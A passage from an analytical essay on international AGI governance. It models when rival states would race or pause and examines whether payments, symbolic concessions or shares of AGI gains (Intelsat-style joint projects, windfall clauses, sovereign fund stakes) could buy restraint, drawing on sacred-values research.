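| 1.6 to 3.7 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

A payment could help where the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the cost is 2, the laggard gains about 8% of the value of a safe win by racing while the leader pauses. A payment of that size, about 820 in the running example, would persuade it to pause.

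The model simplifies a real race to two players who each choose only once and both know how bad a catastrophe would be. It assumes that a pause removes the danger completely and that somebody still wins afterwards, so it describes a delay for safety rather than a permanent ban. If AGI could never be built safely, both states would give up more than the model assumes.

### Why the two models seem to disagree

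A small example can produce both results. Two equal states compete for a prize of 9,900. If either of them builds AGI, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 100,000. The table gives one state's expected payoff compared with the present.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| State races | −5,545 | −1,090 |
| State stops | −10,000 | 0 |

If the rival races, the state does better by 4,455 if it races too, whether a catastrophe would cost 100,000 or 100 million. Tan makes this comparison. If the rival stops, the state does better by stopping, because racing would make it the only cause of the danger. Roussel and colleagues include this second comparison, which favours restraint more as the catastrophe gets larger.

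Their model also makes the danger depend on how careful the winner is. A cautious state that might still win therefore reduces the risk even if its rival races. Above the highest threshold in the table, it pauses whatever the rival does. In Tan's basic model, by contrast, no state can make the world safer by holding back.

Tan discusses a similar disagreement with Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They found that cooperation can be stable if the cost of an uncontrolled AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, since their states choose before the race begins, while in Tan's model it is already under way. Timing doesn't fully explain it, because two states in the middle of a race can still stop if each can see the other doing so. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would let a state wait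 while its rival was far from deployment, but expects it to cause a sprint near the end, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### When racing and pacing are both stable

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change course at any time. Each chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop up to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a steady speed below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by waiting for safety research to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

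The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a.

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum development speed, a is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and b is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't. Between the cutoffs, pacing and unconditional racing can each be an equilibrium. Both firms would generally be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

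With a = 2, b = 1 and safety research at half the maximum speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research runs at nine tenths of the maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Spending on safety could therefore make restraint possible without anyone paying for the restraint itself. In this model, multiplying all profits by a thousand would not change either cutoff or make racing more attractive, because a disaster would destroy those same profits.

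Secrecy can undermine pacing because a firm that hides new systems for a while can build a lead before its rival responds. With the first set of numbers and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, pacing survives only if this delay is shorter than about 0.6 units of time. In one unit, a racing firm can multiply its profits about sevenfold against a rival that stands still. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten the delay. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

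Fudenberg and Koh's firms start level in most of these results, but a real leader might feel it had little to gain from a treaty. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their study of hardware-enabled guarantees, the chips described earlier that could verify or enforce AI agreements, argue that even a state with an 80% chance of winning may gain by joining. They set the value of a kept agreement at 1 and the value of both losing and catastrophe at zero. A state prefers the agreement if

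value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning < 1.

With the figures given earlier (1.5 for winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe), this holds for any state with less than a 74% chance of winning. The claim about an 80% favourite is therefore true only if the risk of catastrophe is at least 17% or the prize is somewhat smaller. At a 10% risk, racing is worth 1.08 to the favourite, so the laggard would have to offer concessions worth 8% of the favourite's present position. Aarne and Petrie mention the possibility of such concessions.

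Aarne and Petrie's result depends most on the value of winning. If winning were worth 100 times what a state has now, the 80% favourite would sign only if catastrophe were almost 99% likely. If unlimited wealth makes life only a sixth better, as in Jones's calibration with a γ of 2, the favourite would sign even with no risk of catastrophe, because the gain would not justify a 20% chance of losing everything. But Aarne and Petrie concede that losing a race is not the same as extinction. If a defeated state kept half of what it values now, the 80% favourite would sign only if the risk of catastrophe were above 23%, instead of 17%.

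### Restraint without payment

In the example with two equal states, neither needs compensation if it is confident that the other will stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Each state has to be about 80% sure that the other will stop before stopping is its better choice. If a catastrophe were five times as bad, being 10% sure would be enough. A worse catastrophe therefore lowers the confidence each state needs, but it doesn't change the choice of a state that is certain its rival will race.

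Money can substitute for some of that trust. A state that thought its rival equally likely to stop or race would want a payment of about 1,680 to stop. If inspections made it more than 80% confident that the rival would stop, it would stop without the payment. A payment might also backfire if the rival receiving it spent it on a secret project. Both states have to be inspected, because each will stop only if it expects the other to.

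Assurance is not enough if a state would race even against a rival that had stopped. In the example, this happens if the loss from a catastrophe is below 89,100, or if that loss stays at 100,000 while the prize grows by more than about 12%. A state that believes the prize is unlimited but the loss is fixed will therefore still want payment, perhaps more than anyone can offer.

That combination of beliefs is strange if restraint is only temporary. A catastrophe would destroy the state's chance of getting the prize later, so the loss grows with the prize. Suppose a pause would remove the danger and leave the state's chance of winning unchanged, and that the state discounts future income by 5% a year. A one-year pause is then worth accepting without payment if racing now carries more than a 4.8% risk of catastrophe, and a five-year pause if the risk is above 21.6%. These thresholds are the same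 whether the prize is 10,000 or a trillion. They assume that someone uses the pause to learn how to control AGI, since otherwise the danger would be the same when it ended.

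## Will states trade sovereignty and security for material benefits?

The prices worked out so far depend on the assumption that an offer of money never makes a laggard less willing to accept restraint, even if it wants 990 and turns down 500. Psychologists have found that this assumption can fail when people regard something as sacred. Offering them money for it can harden their opposition, and a larger offer may harden it further.

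### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a value as sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important and refuses to compare it with ordinary goods. Most parents think of their children this way. Sacred values can also be secular, as racial equality is for many people. Giving up a sacred value for money is a taboo trade-off, while giving up one sacred value to protect another is a tragic trade-off.

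Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to judge a hospital manager. In one version of the story, the manager could spend $1 million on saving a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. In another, the manager had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. People were most outraged when the manager chose the equipment after long deliberation, which scored 5.7 on a seven-point scale. But even a manager who saved the boy scored 3.4 after long deliberation, compared with 1.5 after a quick decision. When the choice was between two boys, people thought better of a manager who deliberated for longer. People therefore objected partly to weighing a child's life against money at all. A government could lose support at home by considering a payment for something its citizens hold sacred, even if it then refused.

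Groups differ in what they hold sacred. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, the idea of buying and selling votes, organs or adoption rights outraged student socialists, liberals and conservatives, but hardly bothered libertarians.

A sacred value differs from a very high price because a larger payment can be less acceptable than a smaller one. In 2005, researchers asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should get. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) reports that respondents found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable. A small sum could replace a lost income or a demolished house, but a large one would suggest that the bomber had acted for money.

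The next table compares three states that have each refused a payment for restraint.

| New offer | State with a very high price | State that expects an infinite average gain | State with a sacred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much money | Might be enough | Not enough | May increase opposition |
| A share of the gains | Might be enough | Might be enough | May increase opposition |
| A concession with no material value | No effect | No effect | May reduce opposition |

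A share might satisfy the state in the middle column because the share grows with the prize. The state in the last column would still see a share as payment for something no one should sell.

### Adding money to a peace deal

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) ran the best-known field experiments on this question, reported in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. They asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students to react to hypothetical peace deals. In each experiment, they randomly showed a third of participants a basic deal, a third the same deal with an added material benefit, and a third the basic deal with an added symbolic concession from the other side. The table gives one of the two sets of deals for each population.

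| Group | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 601 settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claimed right of return |
| 719 students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
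| 535 refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Nearly everyone opposed the basic deals, but some said no benefit to their people could ever justify the compromise. Ginges and colleagues classified these people as holding a sacred value. They made up 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students, and more than four fifths of Palestinians felt this way about the right of return, according to *How Words Could End a War*, an Edge article by members of the research team.

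Money reduced opposition among settlers and students who didn't hold the issue sacred, but it made those who did angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. Among students who held the issue sacred, the symbolic concessions cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half. Among such settlers, they cut the odds of strongly supporting violence by three quarters. Ginges and colleagues designed these concessions to add nothing material to the deal, and they didn't make people more confident that it would work.

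Non-monetary benefits also backfired, including, in some versions, a life of peace and prosperity free from the threat of attack. This matters for AGI because a security guarantee is one of the main alternatives to cash. A laggard might welcome a guarantee as part of a settlement between equals but resent one offered in exchange for giving up its own technology.

These experiments measured anger at hypothetical deals. Even the people whom symbolic concessions made less angry might still have voted against a real deal.

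### Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel to AI because nuclear technology is modern and has both civilian and military uses. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and hand their facilities to the United Nations. Some respondents were told that Iran would also get $40 billion, and others that it would face more sanctions if it refused.

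In the energy survey, 14% of respondents said Iran shouldn't stop the programme however great the benefits. Adding either $40 billion or sanctions made this group approve of the deal less and expect more public anger about it. Neither had a measurable effect on the other respondents.

The statistical evidence is fairly weak. Dehghani and colleagues combined the money and sanctions groups, and the drop in approval was barely significant even on a one-tailed test, which checks for change in only one direction. The participants were 83% male and mostly graduates, and over 40% lived outside Iran.

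The survey about weapons found no backfire, although 13% of participants held the weapons programme sacred. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that nuclear energy is more closely tied to sovereignty than weapons are, and people did rate it as more important for national respect. But the 13% were only 75 people, and the backfire effects in the two surveys didn't differ significantly. If the suggestion is right, it could be harder to pay a country to give up its freedom to develop AI than to give up a military advantage from AI.

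The 14% who held nuclear energy sacred can have more influence than their number suggests, because they felt closer to Iran's government than others did, and a government may need such supporters to get an agreement through. Even so, Iran's leaders accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. Iran kept its enrichment programme under that deal, so its leaders could say they had limited the programme without selling the country's right to it.

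A simple calculation shows what a backlash could do to the price in the running example. Suppose that every unit of payment costs the laggard's government k units in lost support at home. A payment of m is then worth only (1 − k) × m, and the government accepts restraint if

(1 − k) × m is at least 990.

The government would accept 990 if it had no public to answer to, but it needs about 1,240 if k is 0.2 and 1,980 if k is 0.5. If k is 1 or more, no payment is enough, even though the AGI prize is finite. The leader in the earlier single-builder deal would pay at most 1,190, so a deal is possible only if k is below about 0.17. Replacing the money with a share doesn't help if the public objects to the share just as much.

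### When payment weakens consent

Money can also put off people who would have agreed without it. In 1997 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published surveys of Swiss residents about accepting a nuclear waste site. In one survey of 305 people, 50.8% were willing to accept the site without compensation, but only 24.6% with it. In another, of 206 people, willingness fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The offers went up to $8,700 per person, but their size made no difference, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

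Economists call this crowding out, because the payment displaces another reason for saying yes. A resident who would have accepted the site as a civic duty may be less willing to accept it as a commercial deal. Residents may instead have taken the offer as a sign that the site was dangerous, although larger offers should then have worried them more than smaller ones.

Payments don't always backfire. Fines for late pickup made parents collect their children from kindergarten later, but incentives have increased blood donations. The Swiss result is therefore a reason for negotiators to test an offer rather than assume that every offer will backfire.

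Crowding out matters most for states that might accept restraint for free. Two states that both fear losing control of AGI may each be willing to stop if the other does. If one then offers to pay, the other's public may come to see a shared safety measure as a sale of national independence. The offer could also reveal how much the payer expects to gain. A laggard that had thought little about AGI might reconsider after a rival offered it ten times its income to stay away. Paying for inspections that both sides need would be less risky, because the money would have an obvious purpose besides buying the laggard's agreement.

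### How firm are sacred values?

People often say that a value is absolute before they have thought of any exceptions. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) calls a value protected if someone says that no benefit could justify violating it. Baron and Leshner asked people about actions such as causing the extinction of a fish species. In one experiment, they asked roughly three quarters of the 63 participants to try to imagine benefits large enough to justify some or all of the actions. Among participants who were asked to do this for half of the actions, the proportion of protected answers fell from 48% to 34% for those actions and stayed about the same for the rest.

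People also became more flexible when harm was unlikely. In an experiment about genetically engineered wheat, Baron and Leshner varied the chance that the wheat would kill people or wipe out wild species. Some participants said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm. When the benefits were certain, these participants still approved it in 43% of cases if the chance of harm was one in ten million, but in only 7.5% if the chance was one in ten. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". If these participants had given the harm infinite weight, they would have rejected the wheat however small the chance of harm.

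Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as a routine or tragic one. A government would be describing a tragic trade-off if it presented restraint as giving up some national independence to protect its citizens' lives, but a taboo one if it presented the same agreement as a sale for $40 billion.

But flexibility about wheat or fish may not carry over to conflicts between nations. Most of Baron and Leshner's participants were students, and no rival was asking them to give anything up. The participants found exceptions by thinking about their own values, but a foreign government that asked them to look for exceptions might seem manipulative. Baron and Leshner say their results don't predict how people will behave. The settlers and refugees had much more at stake, which is one reason to give their answers more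 weight here.

### Citizens and leaders

A state's decision depends on its leaders, who may be more willing to bargain than the public or may only pretend to be less willing. Atran and Axelrod describe interviews with Israeli and Palestinian leaders in early 2007. Musa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a deal that excluded a right of return, and did so more emphatically when the interviewers added American aid for rebuilding. He said an apology would matter, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. Binyamin Netanyahu, then leader of the Israeli opposition, was open to a deal if Palestinian factions recognised a Jewish state, but he also wanted new textbooks and a border that kept missiles out of range of the main airport.

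For these leaders, a symbolic concession was necessary before serious talks, but not enough for an agreement. A few interviews can't show how leaders in general think, and politicians who expect to negotiate later have good reasons to sound immovable. Their public statements may still limit what they can do. Hamas won the 2006 Palestinian election with 44% of the vote to its main rival's 41%. Ginges and colleagues point out that a shift of a few percentage points can decide whether a leader who favours compromise holds power.

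For decades, the Lakota Sioux have turned down hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills, which the US government has claimed since 1877. They describe their claim to the land as a claim to their identity. Atran and Axelrod treat the refusal as evidence of a sacred value. It may also be sound bargaining, since taking the money would weaken their case for getting the land back. An outsider who sees only the refusal can't easily tell which explanation is right.

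### Can the parties divide what they want?

In bargaining theory, the nearest equivalent to a sacred value is an indivisible issue, one that the parties can't split, such as which of two rivals becomes king. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, accepts that such an issue could in principle prevent a peaceful settlement, but doubts that this explains many wars. Most disputes have several parts, so a state that loses on one can gain on another or receive a payment. States could even take turns or draw lots. Fearon suggests that when an issue seems indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics or something similar rather than the issue itself.

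Politics can change whether a state is willing to sell territory. Denmark sold its Caribbean islands to the United States for $25 million in 1917. As part of the deal, the United States said it wouldn't object to Denmark extending its authority over all of Greenland. When President Trump proposed buying Greenland in 2019, the Danish prime minister called the idea absurd and wouldn't discuss a sale.

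States can compromise on AI development more easily than on who takes a throne. They can limit the size of training runs, set different limits for different uses or delay development by a few years. Each could keep the AI it already has. Decisive strategic advantage is much harder to divide, because two rivals can't both dominate each other. But a state that only wants to avoid being dominated doesn't need that advantage, as long as no one else has it.

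Fearon's argument is about whether a mutually acceptable bargain exists, while the experiments test how people react to an offer, so both can be right. A payment might leave every citizen better off and still fail because they see it as a bribe, and another version with the same material terms might succeed.

### Is AI capability a sacred value?

None of these experiments was about AI, so applying their results to AGI is an extrapolation. The Chinese and American statements described earlier mostly present AI as a tool for growth and security, which states could also get in other ways. The American aim of "global dominance" and Salib's prediction that China will reject permanent second place are more about status, which is harder to replace with money.

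Many governments also use the phrase "sovereign AI" for AI that a country controls or can run for itself. Britain, for example, set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. The phrase doesn't show that governments treat the technology as sacred, since they also use it for ordinary industrial policy and for systems that run on imported chips. In 2024 the Emirati AI company G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a partnership in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion. The Emirates was therefore willing to trade some choice of suppliers for money and technology, but it kept the right to develop AI.

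AI could still become sacred quickly. Iran's nuclear programme was only decades old when Dehghani and colleagues did their survey, and they note that its government had defended it in religious and nationalist language. A government that told its citizens for years that national dignity depended on AI could find it hard to accept payment later, even if it had started saying so only to improve its bargaining position.

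Researchers could test this with the design from Iran. They would first ask people in the United States, China and other countries whether their country should ever agree to stop developing more advanced AI, and whether any benefit could be large enough to justify stopping. They would then randomly assign people to read about a mutual halt alone, with a payment, or with formal recognition of equal status. If the payment reduced support among those who had said that no benefit was enough, that would be evidence of a sacred value. Surveying officials as well would help, since they would negotiate any agreement.

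### Offers that don't look like a purchase

Atran and Axelrod recommend showing respect for the other side's values before discussing money. Their clearest example is from 1951, when Israel badly needed money but refused to discuss compensation with West Germany until the Germans publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the suffering of the Jews in a speech to the West German parliament that September, which made it possible for the Israeli government to accept compensation. Negotiations over reparations followed, though many Israelis still objected and the Israeli parliament approved the talks by only 61 votes to 50.

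An apology's role in an AGI deal is less obvious, because neither side has done the other a comparable wrong. China might want the United States to admit that its chip controls were meant to hold China back, but the US government considers them a legitimate security measure. Atran and Axelrod warn that an insincere or qualified apology can do more harm than no apology.

Equal status is a better concession to offer, because concessions of this kind work best when they mean a lot to one side and little to the other. In 1971, when the United States and China had no diplomatic relations, an American table tennis team visited China and lost match after match. Losing mattered little to the Americans, but the game was a matter of national prestige in China, and the visit contributed to a thaw between the two countries. For AI, the United States could agree to joint leadership of an inspection body,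 or to the same limits and inspections for both countries. This would be a harder concession, because a government that has promised its voters dominance can't easily recognise a rival as an equal.

Universal restraint has an advantage over a single-builder deal because each government can tell its citizens that the other has given up the same thing. In a single-builder deal, only the laggard gives up AGI, so a payment looks more like the price of submission. The laggard could become a partner in the project if it had enough votes to influence decisions. But adding money can backfire even when the sacrifices match. Under the deal described in the Iranian survey, Israel would also have given up its programme, and the offer of $40 billion still caused a backlash.

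An agreement can also be worded so that states keep their principles. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty describes peaceful nuclear energy as an "inalienable right" of its members, even though most of them promise in the same treaty never to build nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could similarly recognise every country's right to develop AI but limit how countries use that right for the next ten years. Atran and Axelrod describe a parallel in Hamas's offers of a renewable truce, which would have postponed its claims without renouncing them. Many Israelis suspected that such a truce would only give Hamas time to prepare for war. A pause in AI development that left every claim open would raise the same suspicion unless inspectors could check what each side was doing.

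A state could also call its AI sacred just to get a better price. Symbolic concessions are a fairly cheap way to test this. If equal status and matching limits make the state more willing to agree, its objection was probably at least partly about respect. If it accepts the concessions and then asks for twice as much money, the payer is back to ordinary bargaining over price.

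## Can a guaranteed share of the gains replace the chance of winning?

A share of the gains, unlike a fixed payment, grows with the AGI prize. A state with a 10% share receives 990 if AGI is worth 9,900, and 990 million if it is worth 9.9 billion. The argument that no finite payment could buy restraint assumed that a state that abstained would receive a fixed, finite amount, which is no longer true if the state has a share.

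### How large a share would be enough?

Suppose the laggard in the running example accepts a single-builder deal, and the builder is certain to succeed without competition. The laggard has an income of 100 and gives up a 10% chance of gaining 9,900. If it decides by expected value, it needs 10% of the gain, because a guaranteed 990 has the same expected value as a 10% chance of 9,900.

The same share works even if the average prize is infinite. The state can't then compare the two options by expected value alone, because both have an infinite average, as does even a one-in-a-million share. But it can compare them at each possible size of prize. Whatever AGI turns out to be worth, a 10% share equals the average value of a 10% chance, and an 11% share is worth more. The state can therefore accept the share without knowing how fat the tail is.

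A risk-averse laggard needs much less, and the share it needs falls as the prize grows.

| γ | Win brings 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.59% | 0.10% | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.011% | 0.0011% |

For a very large prize V and a γ below 1, a sure share s is as good as a chance p of the whole when

(sV)^(1 − γ) = p × V^(1 − γ), so s = p^(1/(1 − γ)).

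V cancels out, and the share settles at 1% when γ is 0.5. When γ is 1 or more, the share keeps falling towards zero. A larger prize makes it easier to agree on a share, even though it made fixed payments harder to agree on.

To see whether one prize is large enough to meet everyone's demands, suppose two states each have an income of 100. One has a 10% chance of winning, and the other has a 90% chance. They could build AGI together and divide the gain.

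| γ of both states | Needed by the state with a 10% chance | Needed by the state with a 90% chance | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 82.6% | 14.7% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 62.7% | 36.7% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 8.3% | 91.6% |

With logarithmic utility, more than a third of the gain is left over after both states receive enough to give up their chance of winning. This surplus exists, even though AGI is no more productive, because each state would accept a smaller average gain to avoid the risk of losing. States that care only about their average gain would give up nothing to avoid that risk, so they gain from a deal only what they save by not racing.

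The builder may fail, in which case a share of its gains pays nothing. In the running example, the leader has an income of 300, and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% if the laggard abstains. Because the leader still fails 40% of the time, the laggard needs a larger share than it would if success were certain. By expected value, the laggard needs 16.7%, which is also the most the leader would give up for the extra ten percentage points. With logarithmic utility, the laggard needs 1.2% and the leader would give up as much as 46%. With a γ of 2, those figures are 0.2% and 87%. The two can therefore reach a deal with room to spare if either is risk-averse.

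### Agreeing before anyone has won

Two actors auditioning for the same part could agree beforehand that whoever gets it will give the other some of the fee. Once the director has chosen, the winner has no reason to agree.

Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. Nobody is sure yet who will build it, or when or where, and most people value extra wealth less as they get richer, so they would benefit from an insurance-like arrangement that redistributes some of the gains. If ten states with logarithmic utility each had an income of 100 and a 10% chance of winning, and winning raised a state's income to 10,000, racing would be worth as much to each state as a sure income of 158. Dividing the gains equally would give each state an income of 1,090.

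This uncertainty is shrinking. The United States and China can already see roughly where they stand, and a state that expects to win will insist on a larger share than one that has no idea who will win. They could still agree on unequal shares, as in the table above, but the room for agreement narrows as one of them becomes more confident.

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that fairness requires sharing the gains. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to the danger from superintelligence, so she should get some of the benefit if it goes well. Compensating her afterwards might be impossible, because she could be dead. They add that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would give every person alive $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. In an extreme case, whether a very rich state gave anything away would matter more than whether it gave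 0.1% or 10%. That may be right about people's needs, but a government deciding whether to stop an AGI programme will want more than a good standard of living for its citizens.

Companies could make a similar promise. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI developers commit in advance to donate a significant share of any profits so large that only a breakthrough that transforms the economy could produce them. A company might, for example, pledge half of its annual profit above 1% of world output. That threshold is over a trillion dollars, more than any company has ever made in annual profit, so the pledge would cost nothing today unless investors already expected such profits.

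The money would go to humanity broadly, and nobody would have to stop building AI to receive it, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to buy restraint. Suppose racing is free and safe, and the laggard would receive a share of the leader's gains whether it raced or not. If it raced and won, it would get the whole gain instead of part of it, so no share below 100% would be enough by itself to make it stop, whatever its γ. If the laggard also had to give up the same fraction after a win, a half would be enough, because winning and losing would pay the same. This is why the share the winner must give up in Tan's model approaches a half. The much smaller shares in the tables apply to a laggard that forfeits its claim if it races.

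### A jointly owned AGI project

Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global system of communications satellites, is a precedent for a jointly owned project with these conditions. The United States was far enough ahead in 1964 to build the system alone, but it brought in European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members contributed capital and received a return on it, satellite service, and free access to inventions and technical data. The US started with 60.1% of the votes and needed another 12.5% for important decisions. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped its votes at 40%.

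Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this into an "Intelsat for AGI". The founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The equity would be divided as follows.

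| Holder | Equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion to its equity |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% | Invest in proportion to their equity |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Half divided equally among countries, half by population |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Sold in stages, with votes only for countries |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it has verifiably not used more than an agreed amount of computing to train AI models without permission, and has not committed cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It would receive part of the 10%, and could buy restricted access to the project's models and trade in products made with AI. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and to give it a fair share of resources that AGI made newly valuable. A country that lost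 its good standing would lose all of this, so the offer is also a threat, and countries that see it mainly as a threat may resent the whole arrangement.

Forethought presumes that the US would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could still join by buying equity. If it stayed outside and every country were in good standing, it would get about 0.9% of the equity, nearly all of it because of its population. If the project were certain to succeed and China's position were like the laggard's, 0.9% would be enough for a state with logarithmic utility if its chance of winning a race was below about 14%, and for a state with a γ of 2 if its chance was below about 47%. A state that maximized expected value would refuse if its chance was above 0.9%. The offer might suit a cautious government that was well behind, but not a confident one. China could also buy more equity from the 23% on sale.

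Forethought says that the specifics are almost certainly wrong and offers them to make the idea easier to assess. One problem is the voting rules. The US could make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Companies can buy equity but can't vote. If they bought the entire 23%, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The accompanying draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote, so under its wording the US could then make even major decisions alone.

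Intelsat's history gives more reason to expect restraint from allies than from rivals. European governments considered threatening to build a competing system, but realised that they lacked the technology and negotiated for the best terms they could get. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded Intersputnik in 1971. Intersputnik remained small and did the Americans little harm, but a small rival AGI project could still be dangerous.

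### Buying shares in AI companies

States could also get a share of the gains by buying stock in the companies that build AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government regulation, with shares owned by people and governments around the world. Even strategic rivals of the host country could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any single country. The company could reserve shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI.

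Bostrom argues that this is close to how AI companies already work and would be fairer than an American government project. The US has about 4% of the world's people, so such a project would exclude the other 96% from ownership. Global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person owns everything), while a nationalised project that benefited all Americans equally would score 0.96.

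Unlike Forethought's equity for countries in good standing, these shares don't require their owner to stop building AI. They can still weaken the owner's reasons to race, because overtaking the company would reduce the value of its investment. In the running example, a 20% stake in the leader's gains would reduce the benefit of racing by 20% for a laggard that maximizes expected value, 66% for one with logarithmic utility and 96% for one with a γ of 2. The laggard with a γ of 2 would spend up to 10 of its income of 100 on racing without the stake, but less than 1 with it.

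The laggard would first have to get the stake. A share bought at its market price isn't compensation, since the buyer has paid for it, and this laggard could never afford 20% of the leader's prospects. At Anthropic's first-day closing share price, 20% of that company alone would have cost about $350 billion. But a government that believes the prize is almost unlimited should think AI shares are very cheap, even at that price. If it can buy them and doesn't, other states have some reason to doubt what it says about the prize.

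Bostrom concedes that the chance to invest is "certainly not enough" at present to make rivals of the US give up their own AGI efforts. It might make them less urgent, or persuade them to step back if racing became obviously dangerous. One obstacle is that the US could restrict exports of the most capable systems. A Chinese investor might then receive dividends while China fell behind militarily.

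The desire for rank is another obstacle. Bostrom observes that someone who wants only personal comforts would hardly notice the difference between owning ten solar systems and owning 1,000 galaxies, but many people and governments also want to be ahead of others. The laggard described earlier that cares only about its share of the two states' combined income would need about 20% of the gain. That is much more than 0.6%, but it doesn't change with the size of the prize.

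### What state funds own now

Several governments already own parts of the companies trying to build AGI. Singapore's state investment fund, GIC, is one of Anthropic's largest investors (CNA, *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO*, 2026). It has invested more than $4.5 billion and owns about 1% of the company (The Business Times, *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC*, 2026). The stake was worth about $15 billion at Anthropic's November IPO price (EconoTimes, *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

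MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its chairman is the national security adviser who also chairs the AI company G42, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX also made large gains from Anthropic's flotation (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*). Qatar's state fund put more money into Anthropic earlier in the year (Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*), and Fortune (2026) lists the Qatari and Omani state funds among xAI's early investors.

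MGX owns parts of three competing developers, so it profits if any of them succeeds. This is something like the pooled arrangement that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But these funds bought their stakes as investments and didn't receive them in return for restraint. None of the funds belongs to China, whose restraint would matter far more.

The stakes are also claims on a company's profits, which may be only a small part of what AGI is worth. If Anthropic built AGI and kept 2.2% of the value, as Nordhaus's innovators did, GIC's 1% stake would entitle it to 0.022% of the total. That isn't necessarily a bad deal for Singapore. If most of the gains spread through cheap products, a country that abstains loses little besides the chance of owning the company that builds AGI, and equity replaces that chance. Equity doesn't replace the taxes a successful developer pays to its own government, or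 that government's influence over it.

### Profits without control

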